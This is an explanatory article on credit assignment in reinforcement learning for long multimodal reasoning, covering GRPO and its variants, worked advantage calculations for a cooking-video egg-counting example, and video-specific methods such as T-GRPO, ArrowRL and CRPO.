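# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning for long multimodal reasoning

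## Learning from a check of the final answer

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions caused a result known only at the end. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that the actions behind high rewards become more likely. In recent years developers have used reinforcement learning to teach large language models to reason. The model writes out its working, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the text that led to a correct answer more likely. Multimodal models, which take in images, video or sound along with text, now learn the same way. The final check yields a single number for all of their working, which can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) or dozens of rounds in which the model calls a tool, for instance to look more closely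 at part of a video.

In the early 1960s, Marvin Minsky used chess to illustrate the credit assignment problem. A program either wins or loses, but a vast number of internal decisions lead to each result, and the result alone does not show which of them mattered. If a task takes a million decisions, a trainer could give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions were nearly independent of one another, and he noted that machines with such independent decisions were weak at solving problems. The alternative was to define success locally, so that the machine is also rewarded for reaching subgoals. Today's standard method for language models is close to dividing credit equally, while many proposed replacements are closer to rewarding subgoals.

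### How a video reaches the model

A language model operates on a sequence of tokens, so a video has to become tokens before the model can use it. Software first samples still frames from the video, usually at even intervals. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026), a paper on making this input cheaper to process, gives the remaining stages as one formula:

$$Z = \Pi(E(U(F)))$$

Here $F$ is the set of sampled frames. $U$ groups every few consecutive frames and cuts each group into small patches. The vision encoder $E$ is a neural network that turns the patches into lists of numbers describing what they show, and the projector $\Pi$ converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The result $Z$ is a sequence of visual tokens that goes in the prompt with the question. If each group has $u$ frames and yields $b$ tokens, then $T$ frames produce $bT/u$ tokens.

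Qwen3-VL, an open family of models from Alibaba, is a typical case. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model merges each 2×2 block of visual features into a single token and places a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames so that it can locate events in time. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in vision-language models, gives token counts for its own setup. Two frames together produce 880 patches, which merge into 220 tokens for Qwen3 models, compared with 299 tokens for the older Qwen2.5. A 64-frame clip therefore takes up about 7,000 tokens in Qwen3 models before they generate any text.

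Sampling a long video means trading detail for coverage. *NEST* (2026), a project on understanding the story of a long video, sampled one frame every ten seconds, or about 720 frames, to cover the whole narrative, even though this lost fine-grained action. In its tests, Qwen3-VL's input came to between 106,000 and 115,000 visual tokens. Different models may also receive different frames from the same video. In the tests for *VideoNet* (2026), a dataset for recognising specialised actions, Qwen3-VL received two frames per second and Gemini 3.1 Pro one, while GPT-5.4 received one per second up to a maximum of 256. Once a video runs past a little over four minutes, GPT-5.4's frames have to be spaced further apart to stay within that maximum.

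The input does not include anything that happens between two sampled frames. This matters for credit assignment because a wrong answer may be caused by the sampling rather than by any token the model wrote.

### States, actions and values

Starting from the prompt, the model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it to the text. A trajectory is everything the model produces for one question, from the first reasoning token or tool call to the final answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, maps the standard terms of reinforcement learning onto text generation as follows.

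The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. For a multimodal model the prompt includes the visual tokens. The action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model itself, with $\theta$ standing for its weights, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability it gives to that token in that state. The reward $R(\tau)$ is a number attached to the finished trajectory $\tau$. Three further quantities describe prospects along the way:

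$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a], \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The value $V$ is the expected reward from a given state, and $Q$ is the expected reward after taking a particular action there. The advantage $A = Q - V$ measures how much better that action is than what the model would do on average.

Suppose the question is what a cook added to the pan after the onions, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Halfway through its reasoning, the model would go on to answer correctly in 40% of attempts, so the value is 0.4. It then writes "garlic", which raises the success rate to 70%, so that token has an advantage of +0.3. A filler word that doesn't change the chance of success has an advantage of about zero. Knowing the advantage of every token would solve credit assignment, but training provides only finished trajectories and their rewards. Credit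 assignment methods differ in how they estimate values and advantages from this data.

Tools complicate the picture slightly. A turn is one model output, usually a tool call, together with the observation it brings back. *PACT* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, treats a trajectory as a series of $T$ turns followed by a final answer $y$. With $k_t$ for the turn at position $t$, that is

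$$\tau = (k_1, \dots, k_T, y), \qquad k_t = (u_t, a_t, o_t)$$

where $u_t$ is a piece of reasoning, $a_t$ a tool call and $o_t$ the observation that returns. (The letter $a$ now stands for a whole call of many tokens.) The model generates everything except the observations, which serve only as context for what it does next, so an extracted video frame or a page of search results receives no credit of its own. Zhang points out that the question of credit then has two layers: which turn was critical, and which tokens within that turn.

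### What the verifier checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a verifier, a rule or program that checks the final answer against a known correct one. A reward that depends only on the final answer or finished product is an outcome reward, while a process reward is given for an intermediate step, turn or segment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a multi-turn task with an outcome reward. The agent may take up to a fixed number of turns, and a verifier then scores the trajectory.

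For video, the rules can be very simple. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong et al., 2025), an early attempt to bring this kind of training to video, used mostly multiple-choice questions, where the predicted option must match the correct one, and numerical questions, where the number must match exactly. A smaller share of tasks had graded rewards. The reward was one minus the relative error for an estimate of a quantity, and a score for word overlap with a reference answer for a free-form response.

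The Qwen team likewise chose reasoning tasks that rules or code could check deterministically. The team had its largest model answer each multimodal query 16 times and discarded any query that the model got wrong every time. About 30,000 queries, text and multimodal together, remained after this stage. Before training each model, the team also removed easy queries, those with a pass rate above 90%. However, when the team evaluated its models on VideoMMMU, a benchmark built on educational videos, it found rule-based scoring too inaccurate and had another model judge the answers.

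### From one reward to every token

The simplest way to learn from such a reward is the policy gradient known as REINFORCE:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward, which training is meant to raise. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the token $a_t$ more likely in the state $s_t$, and the reward sets the size of the move. With rewards of 1 and 0, every token in a correct trajectory is made more likely, while incorrect trajectories contribute nothing to the update. Implementations therefore usually replace the reward with $R(\tau) - b$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. The update then makes the tokens in failed trajectories less likely, and the gradient estimate is less noisy.

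Raising the probability of every token in a correct answer, useful or not, can still teach a model which tokens help, because the updates average out over many trajectories. The mean reward of all trajectories that take action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q(s,a)$ by definition. Over many trajectories, a token that leads to success more often than its alternatives therefore becomes more likely relative to them, while a token no better than the others gains nothing on balance, because they are reinforced equally when the model samples them. A single trajectory gives only a noisy estimate of $Q(s,a)$, and the noise grows with the number of actions that share the reward.

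*DeepSeekMath* compares training methods by writing the gradient of each one as the same sum over tokens, with a coefficient on each token that sets how strongly to reinforce or penalise it. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given examples, the coefficient is always 1, and credit assignment methods are rules for choosing better values.

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the usual algorithm for training language models on human preferences, obtains a separate coefficient for each token by learning a value function. This function is a second network, trained alongside the model, that predicts the expected reward at every position. PPO derives the advantages from those predictions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists two drawbacks. The second network is typically about as large as the model, which adds to the memory and computation needed. And because usually only the last token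 receives a reward, it is hard to train the network to predict accurately at each earlier token.

The same paper introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which drops the second network. For each question the model produces several trajectories. A trajectory sampled during training is a rollout, and the rollouts for one question form a group. The group's own average reward serves as the baseline. If the rewards in a group of $G$ rollouts are $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_G)$, then the advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is

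$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

The right-hand side does not contain $t$. Whatever the token's position, the number is the same.

Take four rollouts for the question about the onions, of which only the first ends in the correct answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433$$

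The correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each of the other three gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If the correct rollout is 600 tokens long, all 600 get +1.73, including the word "garlic", the commas, and any sentence in which the model misdescribed the kitchen. Every token of the three wrong rollouts gets −0.58, even where the model described the right frames correctly and made a mistake in its last line.

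The division by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. Had three rollouts been correct and one wrong, the correct ones would have received +0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73. (Versions differ here. Zhang's survey gives the formula without the division, which would turn the first example into +0.75 and −0.25. Software that computes the standard deviation by dividing by three instead of four gets +1.5 and −0.5.)

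These advantages then enter the objective that training maximises. Each token contributes one term to it:

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

GRPO averages these terms over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the rollout. The clipping, which GRPO inherits from PPO, removes the incentive to move that ratio further once it has shifted by more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours. The last term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. Because each rollout is averaged over its own length, a token in a 4,000-token rollout has a tenth of the weight of one in a 400-token rollout. All the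 tokens in a rollout have the same advantage, but their probabilities change by different amounts, and a probability that was already close to 1 changes little.

The method is crude, but it works. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning with 64 rollouts per question raised its model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The gains on video were smaller. Feng and colleagues designed a variant of GRPO for video, but they also trained a comparison model with ordinary GRPO. With 16 frames as input, the comparison model scored 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned model it started from on each of their six video benchmarks.

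### How long the trajectories have become

Both of those experiments used short answers. *DeepSeekMath* capped each output at 1,024 tokens. Feng and colleagues trained with at most 16 frames per video and groups of eight rollouts, and gave a small bonus to correct answers between 320 and 512 tokens long.

Reasoning has since become much longer. Zhang puts a typical trajectory at around 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. The Qwen team allowed up to 2,048 frames and 224,000 video tokens per question on its video benchmarks. On text benchmarks, it let the same family of models write up to 32,768 tokens, or up to 81,920 on the hardest mathematics and coding tests.

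Zhang reports that tool-using agents take from 10 to more than 100 turns, with totals that routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Recent video agents take fewer turns but process a lot of input in each. *Programmatic Multimodal Memory* (2026) describes an agent that searches long videos by writing code. After reinforcement learning, it inspected 170 frames per question, up from 48 before training, and took in 158,000 input tokens. The number of turns stayed between 9.2 and 10.3 throughout, so training must have mainly changed what the agent did within each turn.

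Video editing allows even longer trajectories. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) studied agents that edit film footage. Its evaluation allowed 100 turns of up to 16,384 generated tokens each, or about 1.6 million tokens in total. One of the trained agents used 11.8 turns on average.

Under GRPO with an outcome reward, every token the model writes in such a trajectory receives one shared number. The alternatives divide the trajectory into smaller units, and there are five sizes in common use:

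- **Trajectory:** one advantage for everything the model produced.
- **Segment:** one for each stretch of text that the method marks off, such as a description of the video or the inference drawn from it.
- **Step:** one for each unit of reasoning, such as a line of a derivation.
- **Turn:** one for each model output, usually a tool call.
- **Token:** one for each token.

The size of the unit that receives credit is a separate choice from the source of the reward. *ProCredit* (2026), a paper on rewarding agents for partial progress, compares several unit sizes using the same progress signal. Task completion was higher with credit by turn than with credit by token, by 8.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 3.6 points for one with 9 billion. At 35 billion, the two were level. The token version spread each turn's reward evenly across its tokens, so it added no information about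 which tokens had helped.

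## Why equal credit for every token fails on long multimodal answers

Suppose a model is given a cooking video and the question "How many eggs go in after the flour?" The cook puts sugar in the bowl, then an egg, then the flour, then three more eggs, so the answer is three. In one rollout, the model correctly places the flour at 1:40 but misses one of the later eggs and counts two. It then correctly states that the egg before the flour doesn't count, and answers "two".

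Suppose this rollout belongs to a group of eight, three of which are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. Every token in this rollout gets −0.77, although the model's only mistake was the count. The update makes the miscount less likely, but it also makes the model less likely to place the flour at 1:40 or to leave out the earlier egg, both of which were right.

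Another rollout in the group mistakes the sugar for the flour. Four eggs follow the sugar, but the model also misses one egg and answers "three". The two errors cancel, so the verifier accepts the answer and every token gets +1.29, including the ones that misidentify the sugar. Luck like this is common when the answer is a small number or one of four options.

When the model uses tools, equal credit can wrongly penalize whole turns. Zhang points out that if the model makes one wrong call at turn 3, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

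### Right on average, but noisy

This is less damaging than it looks, because training never relies on a single rollout. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) starts from the standard result that REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of how to raise the success rate, meaning that the estimate is right on average even though any single sample may be far off.

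Suppose the model correctly places the flour at 1:40 in half of its rollouts. It answers correctly in 60% of those rollouts and 15% of the others, or 37.5% overall. With that average as the baseline, the sentence placing the flour at 1:40 receives an average credit of 0.600 − 0.375 = +0.225, even though training penalises it in the 40% of those rollouts that end in a wrong answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a general version. Let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. The expected GRPO advantage of correct reasoning then approaches

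$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For the flour this comes to 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.484, or about +0.46. The result depends on the assumption that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. On video questions the gap may be small: if most recipes of this type use three eggs, a model that guesses from habit will do about as well as one that watches, and the outcome reward will hardly favour watching.

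Where the gap is real, the main problem with equal credit is variance. Among rollouts that place the flour correctly, the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.49, more than twice the signal of 0.225. It takes about 19 such rollouts for the average to be two standard errors from zero. The number of rollouts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a word that changes the success rate by one percentage point needs more than 9,000.

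Longer answers make the noise worse. Write $g_t$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction that makes token $t$ more likely. A rollout of $L$ tokens with advantage $A$ gives the estimate

$$\hat g = A \sum_{t=1}^{L} g_t$$

Given the text before it, each $g_t$ averages to zero over the tokens the model might have drawn. The terms at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up. If the size of $A$ depends little on any one token, and $v$ is the typical variance of a single $g_t$, then

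$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \approx \mathbb{E}[A^2]\, L\, v$$

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same proportionality between variance and length and checks it on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers sampled 128 answers to one mathematics question, computed the gradient for each, and found that its squared distance from the average grew in proportion to the answer's length. By this rule, going from 500 tokens to 30,000 multiplies the variance by 60, and a trainer would need about 60 times as many rollouts for an equally precise estimate. Strictly, the noise grows with the number of tokens at which the model has a real choice, because $g_t$ is close to zero and adds little noise where the model is almost certain of the next token.

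If training used the true advantage of every token, most of this noise would disappear. Filler words would drop out of the sum, leaving only the decisions that affect the result. The statistical argument for finer credit is that it would give the same average update from fewer rollouts. In practice, a method has to estimate these advantages, and more rollouts won't correct estimates that are systematically wrong.

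### Where GRPO departs from the unbiased estimate

GRPO is almost REINFORCE with a baseline. Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless, even though the mean includes the rollout being scored. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, for a group of $G$ rollouts, the result is $(G-1)/G$ times the unbiased version, which uses the average of the other rollouts as the baseline. For a group of eight, this factor is 7/8, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

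Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximises. If $p$ is the model's success rate on a question, REINFORCE maximises the average of $p$, while GRPO approximately maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so an improvement on a question the model solves 5% or 95% of the time counts more than twice as much as the same improvement on one it solves half the time. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. But both objectives are highest when the model always answers correctly, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one rescaling to another.

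Liu and colleagues also object to dividing each rollout's loss by its length, because this shrinks the penalty per token on long wrong answers and so favours them over short wrong ones. They argue that this may explain some of the growth in answer length that others had attributed to better reasoning. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both divisions, and in their experiments it stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer.

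However, dividing by length also reduces the noise from long rollouts, and He and colleagues calculate that Dr. GRPO's updates are noisier relative to their size than GRPO's. Their method gives long answers less weight while keeping the group's total weight fixed. On a number puzzle, it took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that DAPO, another GRPO variant, reached in 1,000. They describe the method as unbiased, but they prove this by treating an answer's length as unrelated to the direction of its gradient, which can't be exactly right if wrong answers tend to be longer.

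Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, identify another distortion that arises because a group whose rewards are all equal produces no update. With a 10% success rate and groups of eight, the baseline in the remaining groups averages 0.176 instead of the true 0.1, so correct answers to hard questions get too little credit. The effect on training is milder than the title suggests, because a dropped group would have contributed nothing anyway. Leaving it out changes how much the question counts relative to others, but not the average direction of its update.

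These departures all shift weight between questions or between whole answers, without changing how credit is divided between the flour sentence and the egg count within one rollout.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

More rollouts can average noise away, but only if their rewards differ. When all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. This is advantage collapse. For $G$ independent rollouts with success rate $p$, its probability is

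$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

At a 10% success rate, all eight rollouts in a group fail $0.9^8$, or 43%, of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured over 64 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With eight rollouts per group, 44% of groups would give no signal. With 64, 17% still would, partly because the model had solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never.

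*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, reports that the problem of identical rewards within a group persisted throughout ordinary GRPO training and tended to become more common. As a model grows more consistent, there are more questions it always gets right or always gets wrong.

Video adds a cause of its own, because every rollout in a group normally gets the same frames. *FrameGRPO* (2026) and *STRIVE* (2026), two methods that vary the frames or the video, both start from the observation that sampling otherwise explores only different wordings. Suppose half of all possible frame selections show every egg, and the model then succeeds 20% of the time, while the other half miss one and the model always fails. The overall success rate is still 10%. If each rollout had its own selection, eight would all fail 43% of the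 time, as before. If they share one, the figure is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8^8 \approx 0.58$$

If only a quarter of selections are adequate and the model succeeds on 40% of attempts with those, it rises to 75%.

Inadequate frames can also do harm when rewards differ within the group. If seven rollouts count the two visible eggs and the eighth correctly guesses "three", the guess gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. The seven that described their frames accurately get −0.38 each.

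Success becomes rare as chains of reasoning get longer. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and every step has to be right, it completes 10 steps in 60% of attempts and 100 steps in 0.6%. With 100 steps, all eight attempts fail in 95% of groups of eight. *h1* (2025) proves for a simplified model of this kind that training on full-length problems with only an outcome reward needs a batch size that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Rewarding each step or working up from shorter problems avoids this.

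Finding evidence in a long input has a similar problem. *LongRLVR* (2026) studies text, and models the task as selecting chunks of a document and then answering from them. It proves that the gradient for selecting the right chunks vanishes when only the answer is rewarded. This can happen when counting eggs, where looking at the moment the second egg goes in helps only if the model also looks at the first and third. If it finds each of those independently with a probability of 0.2, looking at the second affects the answer in only 4% of rollouts.

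DAPO discards collapsed groups and samples replacements. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used 6,000 one-parameter stand-ins for questions, this gave the fastest learning on the hardest quarter but took 3.5 times as many samples. If the model never gets a question right, neither resampling nor splitting the outcome reward more finely helps, because the reward is always zero. New information does help. For example, a reward for finding the flour would separate better rollouts from worse ones even when all eight miscount. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that in certain settings process rewards let a model learn answers it could not produce before.

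### The process reward inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO already does some step-level credit assignment. They merge the rollouts in a group for as long as their tokens are identical, which produces a tree that branches wherever two rollouts first differ. Each stretch between branching points counts as a step, and its reward is the mean final reward of all the rollouts that pass through it.

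Sullivan and Koller prove that training on these step rewards is the same as training with GRPO on the final rewards alone. The proof assumes that every token in the group has equal weight, as in DAPO, and that the trainer makes only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. When several rollouts share an opening, their terms for each shared token differ only in the advantage, so the sum is the same as if every one of those rollouts had their average advantage.

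In the egg example, suppose four of the eight rollouts open with the same sentence, "The flour goes in at 1:40", and two of those four end correctly. The sentence's step reward is 0.5 and its advantage is (0.5 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +0.26. The rollout that miscounted the eggs lowers the sentence's probability, but the four rollouts together raise it.

How much this helps depends on how long rollouts stay identical. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter text model on mathematics, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. With groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings, but two rollouts that begin with the same word are enough to count as sharing one. They found that the share of tokens inside shared openings rose sharply as the model's validation reward levelled off.

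For long answers, the benefit is probably confined to the start. If two rollouts that have matched so far pick the same next token 99% of the time, 37% of pairs still match after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500. Even a paraphrase, such as "around 1:40" for "at 1:40", puts rollouts on separate branches, and the egg counts that follow are never pooled. After the last branching point, each token gets its own rollout's final reward, and in a 10,000-token trajectory that would be nearly every token.

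The theorem is also an identity, so it describes the update GRPO already makes without reducing its noise. But Sullivan and Koller use it to propose dividing each token's term by the number of rollouts that share that token, so that a common opening no longer counts several times. Their version beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on two small models, which suggests that rollouts of a few thousand tokens overlap enough to matter.

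### What outcome rewards can teach in principle

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) give a more general defence in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They ask how much more data it takes to learn from the total reward alone than from a reward at every step. Their method takes a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, each with its total reward, and uses least squares to find the step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums best match those totals. Training can then use $\hat r$ in place of observed step rewards.

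Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward under the fitted step rewards, and $H$ the number of steps. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy $\pi$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and the theorem assumes that it contains the true one. $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that collected the data. The coverage term $C$ is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often $\pi$ visits a pair to how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$ did. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to a factor polynomial in $H$. But under this bound, doubling the number of steps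 $H$ multiplies the data needed for the same guarantee by eight.

The coverage assumption is hard to satisfy for language models. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so data on one sequence also covers others. A language model's state is the whole text so far, and different texts never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing a related method, that coverage of states and actions then reduces to coverage of entire trajectories. If training makes each of 100 decisions 1.1 times as likely, the full trajectory becomes $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as likely. Bounds for learning from step rewards rely on the same coverage term, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for either kind of reward here.

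GRPO does not use this method either. The theorem shows that, when its assumptions hold, the final rewards contain enough information to recover credit for each step. GRPO does not recover that credit, which fits Jia and colleagues' suggestion that any practical advantage of process rewards probably comes from the limits of current algorithms.

They also prove that using each step's advantage as the process reward, measured under any policy, leaves the best policy unchanged, while using its value $Q$ can lead to a worse one. In the egg example, the model has a 60% chance of success once it has found the flour. Every further sentence that leaves that chance unchanged would earn another 0.6 under $Q$ but nothing under the advantage.

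Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the comparison to a model that gathers its own data as it learns, which is closer to how GRPO works. Their algorithm learns from outcomes with an amount of data polynomial in the number of steps, again provided that coverage is good. They also construct a problem with only two steps, whose reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. Known algorithms need on the order of $d^2$ trials when they receive a reward at each step, but any algorithm that receives only the total needs exponentially many in $d$.

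## Comparing answers given to altered versions of a video

On many video questions, a model that guesses gets almost as much outcome reward as one that watches the video. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) ran an open video model on eight standard benchmarks with the frames in order, shuffled and reversed. On several benchmarks, shuffling or reversing the frames lowered the model's accuracy only slightly or not at all. A model trained on questions like these can get the full reward by using a single frame or by knowing what usually happens in such videos.

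One remedy is to ask the model the same question about a changed version of the video and let the comparison between its answers affect the reward. Each version the model sees is called a view. The methods below create views by shuffling, reversing or mirroring the video, or by removing frames from it. They still give each answer a single advantage, which all its tokens share.

### Shuffling the frames

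In T-GRPO, Feng and colleagues' variant of GRPO, the model answers each video question eight times with the frames in order and four times with them shuffled. Let $p$ be the share of correct answers in the ordered group and $\tilde p$ the share in the shuffled group. If $p \ge \tilde p$, every correct answer in the ordered group receives an extra reward of 0.3. When rewards are graded, a threshold such as 0.5 determines which answers count as correct. The answers from the shuffled group serve only for comparison and do not update the model.

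One example question is how many eggs go in after the flour. With the frames shuffled, the model can still see four eggs but can't tell which came before the flour. If three of the eight answers given with ordered frames are correct, and one of the four given with shuffled frames, then accuracy is higher with ordered frames (0.375 versus 0.25), and each of the three correct answers receives a reward of 1.3 instead of 1.

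The rule is lenient because ties also earn the bonus. A model that ignores frame order and is right half the time in both groups would still receive the bonus for 58% of questions.

Feng and colleagues compared T-GRPO with ordinary GRPO using 16 frames per video. T-GRPO scored higher on all six benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 2.9 percentage points. But the smallest gain was on TempCompass, which tests things like direction, speed and the order of events, and the largest was on the general benchmark VideoMME. If the bonus had mainly taught the model to follow the order of events, the reverse would be more likely. Xue and colleagues also tested whether the released Video-R1 model could tell if a clip was playing forwards or backwards. It scored 50.0% and 51.6% on two sets of clips, the same scores a model would get by giving one answer to every clip. The Qwen model it was built from scored exactly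 the same.

### When every correct answer gets the same bonus

One of the three correct answers about the eggs may come from a proper count, another from the two errors that cancel, and the third from a guess. The success rates of the two groups don't distinguish these cases, so all three answers get the bonus.

GRPO's normalisation can then remove the bonus altogether, as Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Let $c_i$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$. If every correct answer earns the same bonus $C$, the advantage is

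$$\hat A_i = \frac{(1+C)(c_i-\bar c)}{(1+C)\,\sigma_c} = \frac{c_i-\bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

With three correct answers out of eight, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77 whether the bonus is 0.3 or zero.

The temporal bonus has an effect only if the rewards also differ in some other way. Suppose one of the three correct answers also earns the length bonus that Feng and colleagues used, which adds another 0.2. Its advantage is 0.38 higher than that of the other two without the temporal bonus, and 0.30 higher with it. In this case the temporal bonus mostly weakens the length bonus. With graded rewards, it widens the gap between answers above and below the threshold. Neither effect singles out the answers that relied on the order of the frames.

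ArrowRL, the method of Xue and colleagues, makes the comparison for each answer separately. The model writes one answer $\tilde o$ to the reversed video. Each answer $o_i$ to the original then earns

$$r_i = \mathrm{sim}(o_i, o^*) + 0.5\,\big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(o_i, \tilde o)\big)$$

where $o^*$ is the reference answer and $\mathrm{sim}$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, which another language model judges for captions and open-ended answers. In one example, the model described the reversed clip as someone picking up a piece of cheese. For the original, a caption about placing cheese on a table scored 0.8 for dissimilarity, and a vaguer one about arranging cheese scored 0.6. ArrowRL drops the second term when the answer to the reversed video is already close to the reference, since the direction of play then probably doesn't matter.

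On multiple-choice questions, the second term is much less informative. It applies only when the reversed video produced a wrong answer, so every correct answer differs from that answer and gets the same bonus. A different wrong answer also gets the bonus. With only two options, there is no other wrong answer, and the bonus cancels as it does in T-GRPO.

Most of ArrowRL's 24,600 training examples were open-ended, and only about 1,100 were multiple-choice. ArrowRL raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the researchers' own benchmark of temporal direction from 56.2% to 60.7%, while training on the same data without the reverse term gave 55.6%.

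### Training on the altered video as well

Du and colleagues' method, CRPO (Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization), also uses answers to the altered video to update the model. CRPO either mirrors a video left to right or plays it backwards. Before training, a text-only model reads each question with its correct answer and predicts whether either change would alter that answer. It labelled 73.6% of the 21,165 video questions as sensitive only to backwards playback and 20.0% as static, meaning that neither change should alter the answer. In a check of 200 questions, its labels matched human ones on 188.

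The model then writes eight answers to the original video and eight to the altered one. Answers to the original earn 1 if they are correct. The altered videos have no labelled answers, so CRPO rewards an answer to an altered video for differing from the original correct answer or, on a static question, for matching it. Played backwards, the cooking video shows one egg after the flour. CRPO would reward "one", but also the wrong answers "two" and "four". On multiple-choice questions, CRPO adds the option "None of the above", because the new correct answer may not be among the original options.

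Let $b_j$ be 1 if an answer to the altered video responds as expected and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar b$ and $\bar c$ be the success rates on the altered and original videos. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the rewards are

$$R_i = c_i\,(1 + 0.3\,\bar b), \qquad \tilde R_j = 0.5\,b_j\,(1 + 0.3\,\bar c)$$

CRPO subtracts each group's mean reward and divides the results for both groups by a shared standard deviation. If three of eight answers to the original video are correct and four of eight answers to the altered video respond as expected, a correct original answer gets +1.63, a wrong one gets −0.98, and the answers to the altered video get ±0.63. CRPO computes the update for each of those altered-video answers using the altered video.

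The terms containing 0.3 are bonuses shared by every successful answer in a group. They don't cancel completely because the standard deviation is shared, but they only change the balance between the two groups. In this example, removing them would give +1.62, −0.97 and ±0.65, which is nearly the same.

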